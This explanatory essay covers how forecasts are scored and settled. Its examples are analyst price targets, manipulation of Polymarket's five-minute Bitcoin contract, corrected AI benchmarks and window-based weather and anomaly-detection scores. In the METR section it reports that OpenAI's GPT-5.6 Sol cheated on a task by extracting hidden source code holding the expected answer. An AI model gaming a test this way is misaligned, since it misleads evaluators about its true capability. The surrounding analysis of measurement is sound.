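Price ranges can also make it too easy for an analyst to be right. Some analysts publish a "bull" price for a good year and a "bear" price for a bad one next to their target. Hashim and Strong point out that an analyst whose target fails can then argue that the price at least stayed within the range. They tested whether analysts used such ranges to disguise poor targets by comparing US reports from 2008 and 2009 that had a range with similar reports that didn't. The reports with ranges had more accurate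 targets, and Hashim and Strong estimate that the error would have been 23.7% higher without the ranges.

### Comparing analysts with a forecaster who has no skill

Any-time hits are more informative after the scorer subtracts the number expected from luck. Suppose one analyst sets 100 targets at 5% above the current price, on shares with 20% volatility, and prices reach 80 of them. Another sets 100 targets at 20% above the price on similar shares, and prices reach 45. The table implies that a forecaster without skill would have had 81 hits in the first case and 36 in the second. The first analyst is one hit below that benchmark and the second is nine above it, so ranking them by raw hit rate puts them in the wrong order.

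Nine extra hits could still be luck. If the 100 shares moved independently, the number of hits would have a standard deviation of about five, and it would be larger in practice because shares tend to move together. In the study by Bilinski and colleagues, the any-time hit rate rose from 51.7% for targets issued in 2002 to 63.2% for those issued in 2006, then fell during the financial crisis. An analyst who happened to issue most of her targets before a rally would easily beat a driftless benchmark. A scorer can allow for this by setting the same percentage targets on the same days for other shares with similar volatility and counting how many are reached, so that a rally raises the benchmark too.

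Researchers have more often used a benchmark that predicts a price, and their results have depended on which benchmark they chose. Bilinski and colleagues assumed that an unskilled forecaster would expect each share to repeat its return of the past twelve months. The analysts' average error was 9.8 percentage points smaller than that forecaster's, and their targets were either more accurate or equally accurate in 74.5% of cases.

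Repeating last year's return is also a poor forecast, since it implies that a share that has just doubled will double again. When Bilinski and colleagues removed the 5% of shares with the strongest recent gains, the analysts' advantage shrank to 7.7 points. They didn't compare the analysts with a forecast of no change, because investors expect some return for holding shares and would be unlikely to use such a forecast. That is a fair objection to using it as investment advice, but the comparison would still show whether the analysts' targets add any accuracy.

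Almeida and Gaspar (2020), in *Accuracy of European Stock Target Prices*, used a steadier benchmark, the current price compounded for a year at the share's average past return. They compared it with Bloomberg's average of analysts' twelve-month targets for 50 large European companies from 2004 to 2019. Both forecasts performed poorly. Weekly changes in the analysts' targets explained none of the variation in the corresponding price changes a year later, and changes in the compounded price explained 0.1%.

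Almeida and Gaspar used weekly changes because targets and prices both trend over the years, and two trending series can look closely related even if neither helps to predict the other. When they compared price levels instead of changes, targets appeared to explain 81% of the variation in later prices, a result they dismiss as spurious. Using weekly changes makes the test hard, because a target could be roughly right about the price a year later even if its weekly changes were uninformative. The choice of companies may also have helped the compounding rule, because they picked the 50 that had stayed longest in a leading European share index, and such companies have usually done well.

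### Counting the distance from the target

Measuring a target's distance from the share price removes most of the reward for easy targets. If a share rises from 100 to 130 and stays there, targets of 101 and 125 both count as hits, but the first has an error of 29 and the second an error of 5. Bilinski and colleagues explain that an investor who sells at a cautious target sells early and misses the rest of the rise.

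Studies express the error in a target as a percentage, but some divide by the starting price and others by the final price. If an analyst sets a target of 120 on a share that falls from 100 to 50, the error is 70% of the starting price but 140% of the final price. Dividing by the final price makes overestimates look worse, so errors from two studies are comparable only if both divide by the same price.

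A simpler method counts a target as right if the final price falls within a set range around it. Market Index's *Why your ASX stocks never hit analyst target prices* (2026) did this for 217 Australian shares and found that 42, or 19%, finished within 10% of the average target analysts had set a year earlier. Shares fell short of their targets almost twice as often as they beat them, and 26 finished more than 50% below target.

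The 19% is low, but it should also be compared with a benchmark. A driftless share that starts at 100 and has 30% volatility has only about a 22% chance of ending the year within 10% of a target of 120. The shortfalls are more informative because they show that the errors tended to be in one direction. A band also counts a share that rises far above its target as a failure, which suits a test of forecasting but may not bother the share's owners.

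### Targets written by AI systems

Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, compared professional analysts with four "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, chose 25 large US companies and collected reports on them from two research firms for the first two quarters of the 2025 fiscal year. They then had each agent write matching reports. These are the results for the first firm, six months after the reports:

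| | Hits | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's analysts | 40.0% | 30.2% | +3.6% |
| Grok | 44.1% | 49.3% | +25.1% |
| OpenAI | 46.2% | 27.4% | +4.3% |
| Perplexity | 56.4% | 19.1% | +11.0% |
| Gemini | 57.1% | 28.0% | +8.4% |

Grok had more hits than Firm A's analysts, but its average error was more than 50% larger. Its targets were also far too high on average, which suggests that some missed by a very wide margin. The other three agents beat Firm A's analysts on both hits and error. Firm B's analysts did better than Firm A's, with a hit rate of 55.6% and an error of 12.9% at six months. None of the agents that wrote reports in Firm B's format matched either figure.

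In the main text, a hit means that the price reached the target within the period, which sounds like the any-time rule. But the formula in the appendix uses only the price at the end of the three or six months. If the researchers followed the formula, Grok's results show that hits and errors can conflict even under a fixed-date rule. The test may also have come too early. Haque and colleagues note that analysts typically forecast the price twelve months ahead, so a price that hadn't reached its target after six months may have had another six months to get there.

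There were at most 50 reports per firm, so Grok's lead over Firm A in hits amounts to about two reports. The agents wrote their reports after the professionals had published theirs, in some cases after the companies had announced their earnings. Haque and colleagues told the agents to ignore anything later than the professional report and found that nearly all the agents' citations met this rule. But a page can influence an agent that doesn't cite it. Publishing the agents' targets before anyone knows the outcome would remove that doubt.

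## Choosing the reading that settles the question

Researchers who score share-price targets can usually trust the recorded share price. In other settings, the reading used to settle a forecast is less reliable. A price feed can contain a misprint, a trader with money at stake can move a price for a few seconds, and a testing organisation can publish a score that it later corrects.

Suppose a contract pays out if Bitcoin's settlement value at the end of the hour is at least $100,010, and Bitcoin has traded at exactly $100,000 for the last minute. The table shows what 60 one-second readings would produce in two cases. In one, a single reading is $6,000 too high. In the other, a buyer lifts the price by $60 for the last ten seconds.

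| Settlement value | One misprint of $106,000 | Ten seconds at $100,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading | $106,000 if the misprint comes last, otherwise $100,000 | $100,060 |
| Mean of all 60 readings | $100,100 | $100,010 |
| Median of all 60 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest fifth | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Highest reading | $106,000 | $100,060 |

If only the last reading counts, the buyer only needs to raise the price by $10 for one second. If the mean counts, she has to raise it by $60 for ten seconds or by $10 for the whole minute, which costs far more. The mean gives less protection against the misprint, because a $6,000 error in one of the sixty readings still moves it by $100, enough to trigger the payout. Neither a brief push nor a misprint would have much effect on the median or the trimmed mean, but neither would a real jump on news in the last ten seconds.

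An error or manipulation at any point in the period can distort the highest reading. If one reading in 100,000 is far too high, an any-time contract with a reading every minute for a year has a more than 99% chance of including at least one such reading. A manipulator can also pick the moment, such as a weekend night when few people are trading and a small order moves the price a long way.

### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

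On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at or above its starting price. A new one begins every five minutes. Until August, the starting and closing prices were each a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges into one. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found strong signs that some traders bought the contract and then moved Bitcoin's price just before the close.

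Combining prices from many exchanges did not protect the contract. Traders who profit from price gaps keep prices on the exchanges close together, so pushing the price on Binance, the largest exchange, can move the combined price too.

A manipulator may be able to move Bitcoin's price enough to decide a small contract, even though the Bitcoin market is much larger. In a typical five minutes, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But the manipulator only has to move the price in the last few seconds, and she may not have to move it far, since the median change over five minutes was less than 0.07%.

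Dai and colleagues measured the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, known as order flow. They compared the first eight weeks of the contract with a period in 2025 before Polymarket offered any contract of this kind. Relative to the rest of each five-minute cycle, order flow in the last ten seconds was about 50% higher after the launch.

Two further findings suggest that people were trying to influence the result. In about 6% of cycles, Polymarket traders still gave each side a 40–60% chance ten seconds before the close, so a small push could decide the outcome. The jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in those cycles as in the others. The price moves also tended to reverse, which would not be expected if real news had caused them. Within ten seconds after the close, about a quarter of the final move disappeared in the near-even cycles and about a tenth in the rest.

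To measure the effect on outcomes, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in the last ten seconds of each cycle by the typical ten-second order flow earlier in the same cycle. They labelled the top tenth, about 1,600 cycles, as manipulated. When traders gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, that side lost 1% of normal cycles, but 34% of the manipulated cycles in which the late trading went against it.

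There were 304 of those cycles, so about 104 of roughly 16,000 contracts had a near-certain outcome overturned. Most people who held a near-certain contract were paid as expected. But a contract that costs 5 cents and pays $1 a third of the time is extremely profitable, even for someone who spends some money on Bitcoin trades to bring about the result.

### Who the manipulators were

A public blockchain records every trade on Polymarket and the digital wallet that made it, but not the owner's name. Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. They made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated cycles, and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost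 $0.6 million.

Dai and colleagues point out that they identified these wallets by their profits and did not observe intent. A trader could have qualified through luck or unrelated information. Any group of wallets chosen for its profits will have made money, so the $8.2 million is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. The definition labels a tenth of cycles "manipulated", so that label also needs care.

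The evidence from Binance is stronger because it doesn't depend on who made money. The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold contracts on a rise in Bitcoin loses if the price goes up, so she might buy Bitcoin to offset the loss. Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small move in Bitcoin barely changes the contract's value, so there is little to hedge. Yet late trading reversed the expected outcome of many of those contracts. Second, market makers' exposure built up gradually over the five minutes, while the burst of trading on Binance came only at the end. These arguments make hedging an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but they can't prove that any particular wallet was used to manipulate the price.

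### What changed with a 60-second average

The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would change the rule. For the five-minute contract, it switched both the starting and closing prices to a 30-second average on 7 August, then to a 60-second average on 14 August. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds now moves the closing value a sixth as much as before.

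In the November version, Dai and colleagues compare the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days from 14 August. The excess order flow in the last ten seconds fell from 30% to 13%, and the additional excess in near-even cycles disappeared. Large late trades also stopped changing the results. This table shows how often the less favoured side won in the contract's first eight weeks and under the 60-second average:

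| Chance traders gave the favourite | Feb–Apr, normal cycles | Feb–Apr, large push for the underdog | Aug–Oct, normal cycles | Aug–Oct, large push for the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 3% |

For the later period, Dai and colleagues took the traders' odds 60 seconds before the close instead of ten, because five-sixths of the average is already fixed with ten seconds left.

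The results in the last column would have improved even if manipulators had kept trading just as heavily, because a late trade now has much less effect. The change in order flow is better evidence about behaviour, and it suggests that people stopped making large trades in the cycles where those trades used to be profitable. Dai and colleagues also checked whether manipulators had begun to spread their trades over the whole minute, and found little sign of it.

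The suspected manipulators' profits almost vanished. In the 79 days before the switch, 921 wallets met the test for manipulators and made $7.4 million in manipulated cycles. In the 79 days from 14 August, the same wallets made about $8,000 in such cycles. Only 323 of them still traded the contract. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because some of the 921 had made their earlier profits by luck and were unlikely to repeat them.

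The share of cycles labelled as manipulated fell less sharply, from 10.3% to 6.2% under the same threshold. Unless people kept trying to manipulate cycles for no gain, many of the cycles labelled before August probably contained ordinary bursts of trading too.

A longer contract also seems to discourage manipulation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also used single readings, but its launch raised order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, and the price did not detectably reverse afterwards. If Bitcoin follows a random walk, its typical distance from the starting price is about 1.7 (√3) times as large after fifteen minutes as after five, so a push of a given size decides the result less often. In a contract that lasts a year, the price will rarely be close to the named level on the last day, but if it is, a push in the last few seconds can still decide the result, and far more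 money may be at stake.

### AI records that someone later corrects

Averaging doesn't help if every reading contains the same mistake. This often happens with tests of AI systems, because a wrong answer in the answer key lowers the score of every system that gets the problem right. Questions about AI progress also tend to use the best result published so far, so a single inflated score can settle them.

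METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely used measures, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it, that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. A co-author of the measure warned in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision, and explained that the horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently.

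In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in the statistical model behind the horizons. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If METR had published a record horizon of 5 hours and then cut it by 20%, to 4 hours, a forecast of a record of at least 4.5 hours would have been right by the original figure and wrong by the corrected one. The correction could also change whether a forecast of the growth rate was right. If an earlier model's horizon stayed at 1 hour, growth would have been fivefold before the correction and fourfold after it.

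The measure is also much less precise than the thresholds that people bet on. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. A model that beats a threshold by 10% may therefore be no better than one that just misses it.

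Sometimes the tester also has to decide whether a success was genuine. METR (2026) reported in June that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A question about the longest horizon needs a rule for such runs, because counting them as successes would give a higher record than counting them as failures.

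### FrontierMath's corrected problems

A faulty test can mislead forecasters for longer than a faulty price. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50.

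Suppose a system had solved 24 of the original 50 problems, or 48%, and none of those 24 were among the problems Epoch later removed. Its score on the remaining 43 would be 56%, even if none of the 12 corrections helped it. A forecast that a system would reach 50% would therefore be wrong on the old set and right on the new one.

Correcting a benchmark sometimes requires running models again, not just re-marking their old answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faults that Epoch found in January 2026. One was in the grading program, so Epoch could re-mark old answers. The other was in the wording of a problem, so Epoch ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, but not on lower-scoring models. This hardly matters for a question about the best score, but it could affect one about how much a weaker model had improved.

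According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of AI posts on Backlist, the June update raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This kind of correction therefore affects questions about which company has the best model less than questions about reaching a particular score. Epoch keeps the old and new versions on separate pages, so a question that says only "FrontierMath Tier 4" could refer to either.

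### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Two valid results can also disagree. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two best scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

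The score also depended on how much reasoning the testers asked for:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A prediction that an AI system would reach 90% was right with one harness and wrong with the other. With a threshold of 99%, the question would have resolved Yes at only one of the six settings, even with the Provider Adapter harness.

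ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with tools its own developer designed. Neither is the "true" score, so whoever writes a forecasting question has to choose one.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement was about eightfold instead of nearly thirteenfold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the set-up mattered for Sol.

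The problem gets worse if anyone's results count. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI models, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. A question that accepts "any published score" could settle as Yes because of a score published by a company that wants to advertise its product.

### The longest time horizon in 2026

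The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which people forecast the longest 80% time horizon achieved by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 3 hours among the general public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

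The words "longest horizon achieved by the end of 2026" could mean at least three things. Suppose METR publishes a record of 4.2 hours in early December and then corrects a mistake, lowering every horizon by 20%, so its page shows 3.4 hours on 31 December. In February it discovers that the leading model had cheated on several tasks, counts those runs as failures and lowers the record to 3 hours. These events are invented, but each resembles something that happened in 2026.

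| Rule | Possible wording | Result | Closest median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ever published | "The highest 80% time horizon that METR publishes for any model by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026. Later changes to a published value do not count." | 4.2 hours | Superforecasters |
| Value shown on the date | "The highest 80% time horizon that METR's page shows at 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026." | 3.4 hours | Experts |
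| Value after later corrections | "The highest 80% time horizon that METR's page shows on 30 June 2027, counting only models for which METR had published a value by 31 December 2026." | 3.0 hours | General public |

The first rule prevents anyone from reopening the result. It also gave forecasters some certainty early, because from 8 May the answer could not be less than 3.1 hours and the public's median was bound to be too low. But it rewards people for predicting METR's mistakes as well as its measurements, so it mainly suits questions about what METR will announce.

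The second rule corrects the mistakes METR finds in time and still gives an answer at the end of the year. It suits a prediction market, where people don't want to wait six months for their money. The third rule is best for judging who understood AI progress, provided METR keeps checking its old results. It needs a final date, since corrections could otherwise go on indefinitely.

All three wordings also need to deal with changes in the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People who forecast in the spring had the earlier tasks in mind. The fairest rule would use those tasks if METR still publishes results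 for them, and otherwise take the last value from before the change. That value may be out of date, but it measures what people were asked to predict.

METR may also publish a model's results some time after its release, or skip the model altogether, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model released in December 2026 might get its first horizon in February 2027. It would count if "achieved by the end of 2026" referred to the release date, but not under any of the wordings in the table.

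Question writers sometimes cancel a question if its measure changes too much. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* can resolve as N/A if the question becomes ambiguous. A comment on it describes an informal poll of METR staff, who gave an average 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, on the condition that METR was still reporting something similar to its current measure. Such a condition protects forecasters from an unfair result, but it also removes the question when progress has outgrown the test.

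Using a different source could change the answer even more. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results implied. Unlike much of a company's work, METR's tasks have clear criteria for success. Both sources may be accurate about different kinds of work, so a question about "the longest task AI can do" has no single answer unless the question writer specifies which source to use.

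### Checklist for the question writer

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who has to publish the result, where, and what to do if they stop | "Only scores on ARC Prize's own leaderboard count. If it closes, use the last archived copy." |
| Time | The exact deadline, and whether it applies to a model's release, its test or the publication of the result | "ARC Prize must publish the score by 23:59 UTC on 31 December." |
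| Test set-up | The version of the test, the harness and any limits on reasoning effort or cost | "ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private, Standard harness, any reasoning effort." |
| Corrections | Whether they count, and until what date | "Use the score shown on 30 June. Ignore later changes." |
| Outliers | How to treat misprints, brief price spikes and test runs with cheating | For a price: "Use the median of the last 60 one-second readings." For a test: "Count runs with confirmed cheating as failures." |

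## Crediting forecasts that are right but early or late

A forecaster can predict the right event and still score badly because it came a few hours later than predicted. If she forecasts rain from 12:00 to 14:00 and it rains from 14:00 to 16:00, hour-by-hour scoring counts two false alarms and two misses, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of no rain would have scored better, with only two misses.

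Forecasts of amounts have the same problem. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (Antonio, 2026) shows that if a forecast has the right average and a correlation of r with the outcome, its squared error is lowest when it varies only r times as much as the outcome. A forecaster who expects a short storm but is unsure of the hour therefore gets the best score by predicting lighter rain over a longer period.

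### A month of solar wind

The solar wind is a flow of charged particles from the Sun, and fast streams of it can disturb satellites and power grids. In *Time-Window Approaches to Space-Weather Forecast Metrics*, Owens (2018) compared an hourly forecast of solar wind speed near Earth with measurements from mid-October to mid-November 2006. The forecast included all three fast streams that arrived, and its peak speeds were off by only 40 km/s on average. But it predicted the streams 0.7 to 2.2 days too early. For comparison, Owens scored a constant prediction of 432 km/s, the average for the month.

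| | Forecast | Constant 432 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 114 km/s | 98.9 km/s |
| Mean absolute error | 84.6 km/s | 85.0 km/s |
| Hours wrong about whether the speed was above 500 km/s | 233 of 655 | 192 of 655 |

The constant never predicted a fast hour, so it missed all 192 of them but raised no false alarms. The forecast caught 68 and raised 109 false alarms. Owens accepts these scores as fair but points out that the constant would be useless for almost any practical purpose.

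Developers who tune a model to such a score may make it less useful. The forecast's correlation with the measurements was 0.28. By Antonio's formula, shrinking the forecast's swings to 28% of the size of the real ones and removing any error in its average would have cut the root-mean-square error to about 95 km/s. That is lower than the error of either prediction in the table, but the predicted streams would still have arrived on the wrong days.

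One month is weak evidence of how good such forecasts usually are, and Owens had adjusted this forecast afterwards to match the measurements more closely. He used it to show what the scores miss.

### Comparing fractions of a window

Rainfall forecasters deal with misplaced showers by comparing how much of a neighbourhood is wet instead of checking each point on the map. Owens adapted their method, the fractions skill score, by replacing map squares with hours:

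1. Choose a threshold, such as 500 km/s, and a window length.
2. For each window, work out the fraction of hours above the threshold in the observations (o), the forecast (f) and a simple baseline (b).
3. Average (f − o)² over all windows, and do the same for (b − o)².
4. The score is 1 minus the first average divided by the second.

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the baseline scores 0. Sliding the window an hour at a time keeps the result from depending on where the windows start.

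Here is the calculation for the rain forecast with a four-hour window and a baseline of no rain. It uses counts of rainy hours, because dividing every count by four would not change the score.

| Window starts at | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy hours observed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Rainy hours forecast | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
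| Squared error of the forecast | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Squared error of "no rain" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 14 |

The score is 1 − 12/14 = 0.14, so at this window length the forecast is slightly better than predicting a dry day. The next table gives the results for other windows, assuming dry weather for a long time before and after.

| Window | Rain forecast 2 hours early | Rain forecast 6 hours early |
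|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 hours | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 4 hours | 0.14 | −1.00 |
| 6 hours | 0.45 | −0.91 |
| 12 hours | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 24 hours | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The solar wind forecast scored −0.21 with one-hour windows and 0.20 with 45-hour windows. It beat the baseline once the windows were longer than about 20 hours, so it might help someone planning by the day but not by the hour. With a window of nearly the whole month, the score was close to 1, but that shows only that the forecast predicted about the right number of hours of fast wind (177, against 192 observed).

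The method helped even more with a quantity that changes sign. Owens took measurements of the solar wind's magnetic field during a storm in July 2000, smoothed them and shifted them by 18 hours to imitate a forecast. Because the field reverses direction during such a storm, the shifted version often had the wrong sign. It did worse than a prediction of roughly zero throughout when scored hour by hour, but better when scored with windows of about 10 to 30 hours.

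A constant forecast that never predicts a fast hour is easy to beat over long windows, though. Owens's figures imply that marking a random 30% of hours as fast would have scored a little under 0.4 with 45-hour windows, well above the forecast's 0.20. Over 45 hours, the random hours average out to a steady 30%, which is effectively another constant forecast. Placing three streams of realistic length on random dates would have scored about −0.2. The forecast therefore did contain information about timing, but vague forecasts still had an advantage with the wider window.

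The original rainfall formula divides by the average of f² + o² instead of the baseline's error. It gives the rain forecast 0.57 with a four-hour window, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Antonio found that forecasters can often raise the original score by predicting events too frequently. A version with a fixed baseline, like the one Owens used, avoids this but tends to favour flat forecasts more strongly. The usual pass mark for the original is a little over one half, but forecasts below it can have considerable skill, so Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, derive the score of a random forecast to use as the pass mark instead.

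Some forecasters check whether an event occurs anywhere in the window instead of averaging over it. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) counts a storm as present at a point if there is one anywhere in a surrounding square about 33 km wide. This applies the any-time rule to space, so how much of the square the storm covers makes no difference.

### Partial credit in the US influenza contest

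Tolerance can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. In FluSight, a contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), teams gave probabilities for quantities such as the week when influenza would peak. The organisers considered a forecast one week off to be accurate enough, so they added the probabilities for the correct week and the weeks on either side, and took the logarithm of the sum. In an example from *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017), a forecaster gives 10%, 30% and 20% to weeks 19, 20 and 21, and the peak comes in week 20. Her score is ln 0.6 = −0.51, where 0 is perfect. The ordinary log score would be ln 0.3 = −1.20.

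*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight* (Bracher, 2019) explains why this score is not proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely. If she reports those probabilities, her expected score is −0.27. If she instead claims to be certain of week 4, every week she thinks possible is within one week of her forecast, so she is sure of a perfect 0. The best report may even give the most likely week no probability. If she believes week 2 has a 60% chance and the rest is spread over weeks 3 to 6, she does best by reporting about 91% for week 3 and 9% for week 5.

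Adding the probabilities of neighbouring weeks gives the same score, apart from a constant, as blurring the forecast and then applying the ordinary log score. A forecaster therefore does best by submitting a forecast sharper than her beliefs, so that the blurred version comes close to what she believes.

Bracher tested this on forecasts that a Los Alamos National Laboratory team had submitted for the 2016/17 season. Sharpening them improved the average score for all seven quantities in the contest. The score rose from −0.39 to −0.33 for the week when the season began, and from −0.30 to −0.19 for the level of influenza one week ahead. The altered one-week-ahead forecasts, however, were spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to health officials. Bracher strongly doubts that any team sharpened its forecasts deliberately, but a team that tunes its model to the contest score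 could do it without noticing.

The organisers had argued that their score measured accuracy of practical importance and was less sensitive to later data corrections. Those are reasonable aims, but a proper score can also penalise near misses less than larger ones. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) reports that the CDC and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub had moved to the interval score, which is proper. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus ten times the outcome's distance outside it. If the interval runs from week 3 to week 5, the penalty is 2 if the peak falls inside it, 12 if the peak comes in week 6 and 22 if it comes in week 7.

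### One hit for a whole episode

Anomaly detectors are programs that watch readings from factories, servers or spacecraft for signs of a fault or an attack. Researchers usually score them by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where the precision P is the share of flagged moments that were abnormal and the recall R is the share of abnormal moments that the detector flagged. Since 2018, many researchers have applied "point adjustment" before computing F1. If the detector flags any moment in an abnormal episode, they count the whole episode as found, reasoning that one alert is enough for someone to act.

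Point adjustment is an any-time rule, and it greatly favours random flags. Suppose a detector flags 1% of moments at random and each episode lasts 500 moments. The chance of at least one flag in an episode is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If 5% of all moments are abnormal, the detector's F1 is about 0.91 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard datasets:

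| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best published method, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best published method, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Mars rover (MSL) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Soil-moisture satellite (SMAP) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

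With point adjustment, random scores ranked first on every dataset except the server data, though only narrowly on the Mars rover data. The server episodes were short, averaging 90 moments, so random flags missed more of them. Without the adjustment, the best methods scored far above random on three datasets but only slightly above it on the Mars rover data.

One alert is enough for many users, but a single hit earns credit for 500 moments, while a false alarm counts as only one. A million moments in the example would contain 100 episodes, and the random detector would find about 99 of them while raising some 9,500 false alarms. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark for industrial use, counts each episode once, which would cut the random detector's precision to about 1%. It also has a rule that credits an alarm only if it comes soon enough after the episode begins. Kim and colleagues proposed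 counting the whole episode only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it.

Lyu (2026) reports in *Did We Actually Fix It?* that researchers now mostly use newer measures. Lyu tested these measures by running random detectors on 250 data series and counting how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score, first with one run and then with the best of several. Reporting only the best run is common in machine learning.

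| Measure | One random run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Timing error forgiven, in episode lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | At least 4 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 2 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.5 |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for flags close to an episode. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR both combine results over many alarm thresholds and time tolerances, but only VUS-PR uses precision. Abnormal moments typically made up 0.34% of a series, so a random detector's precision stayed very low no matter how many times Lyu ran it.

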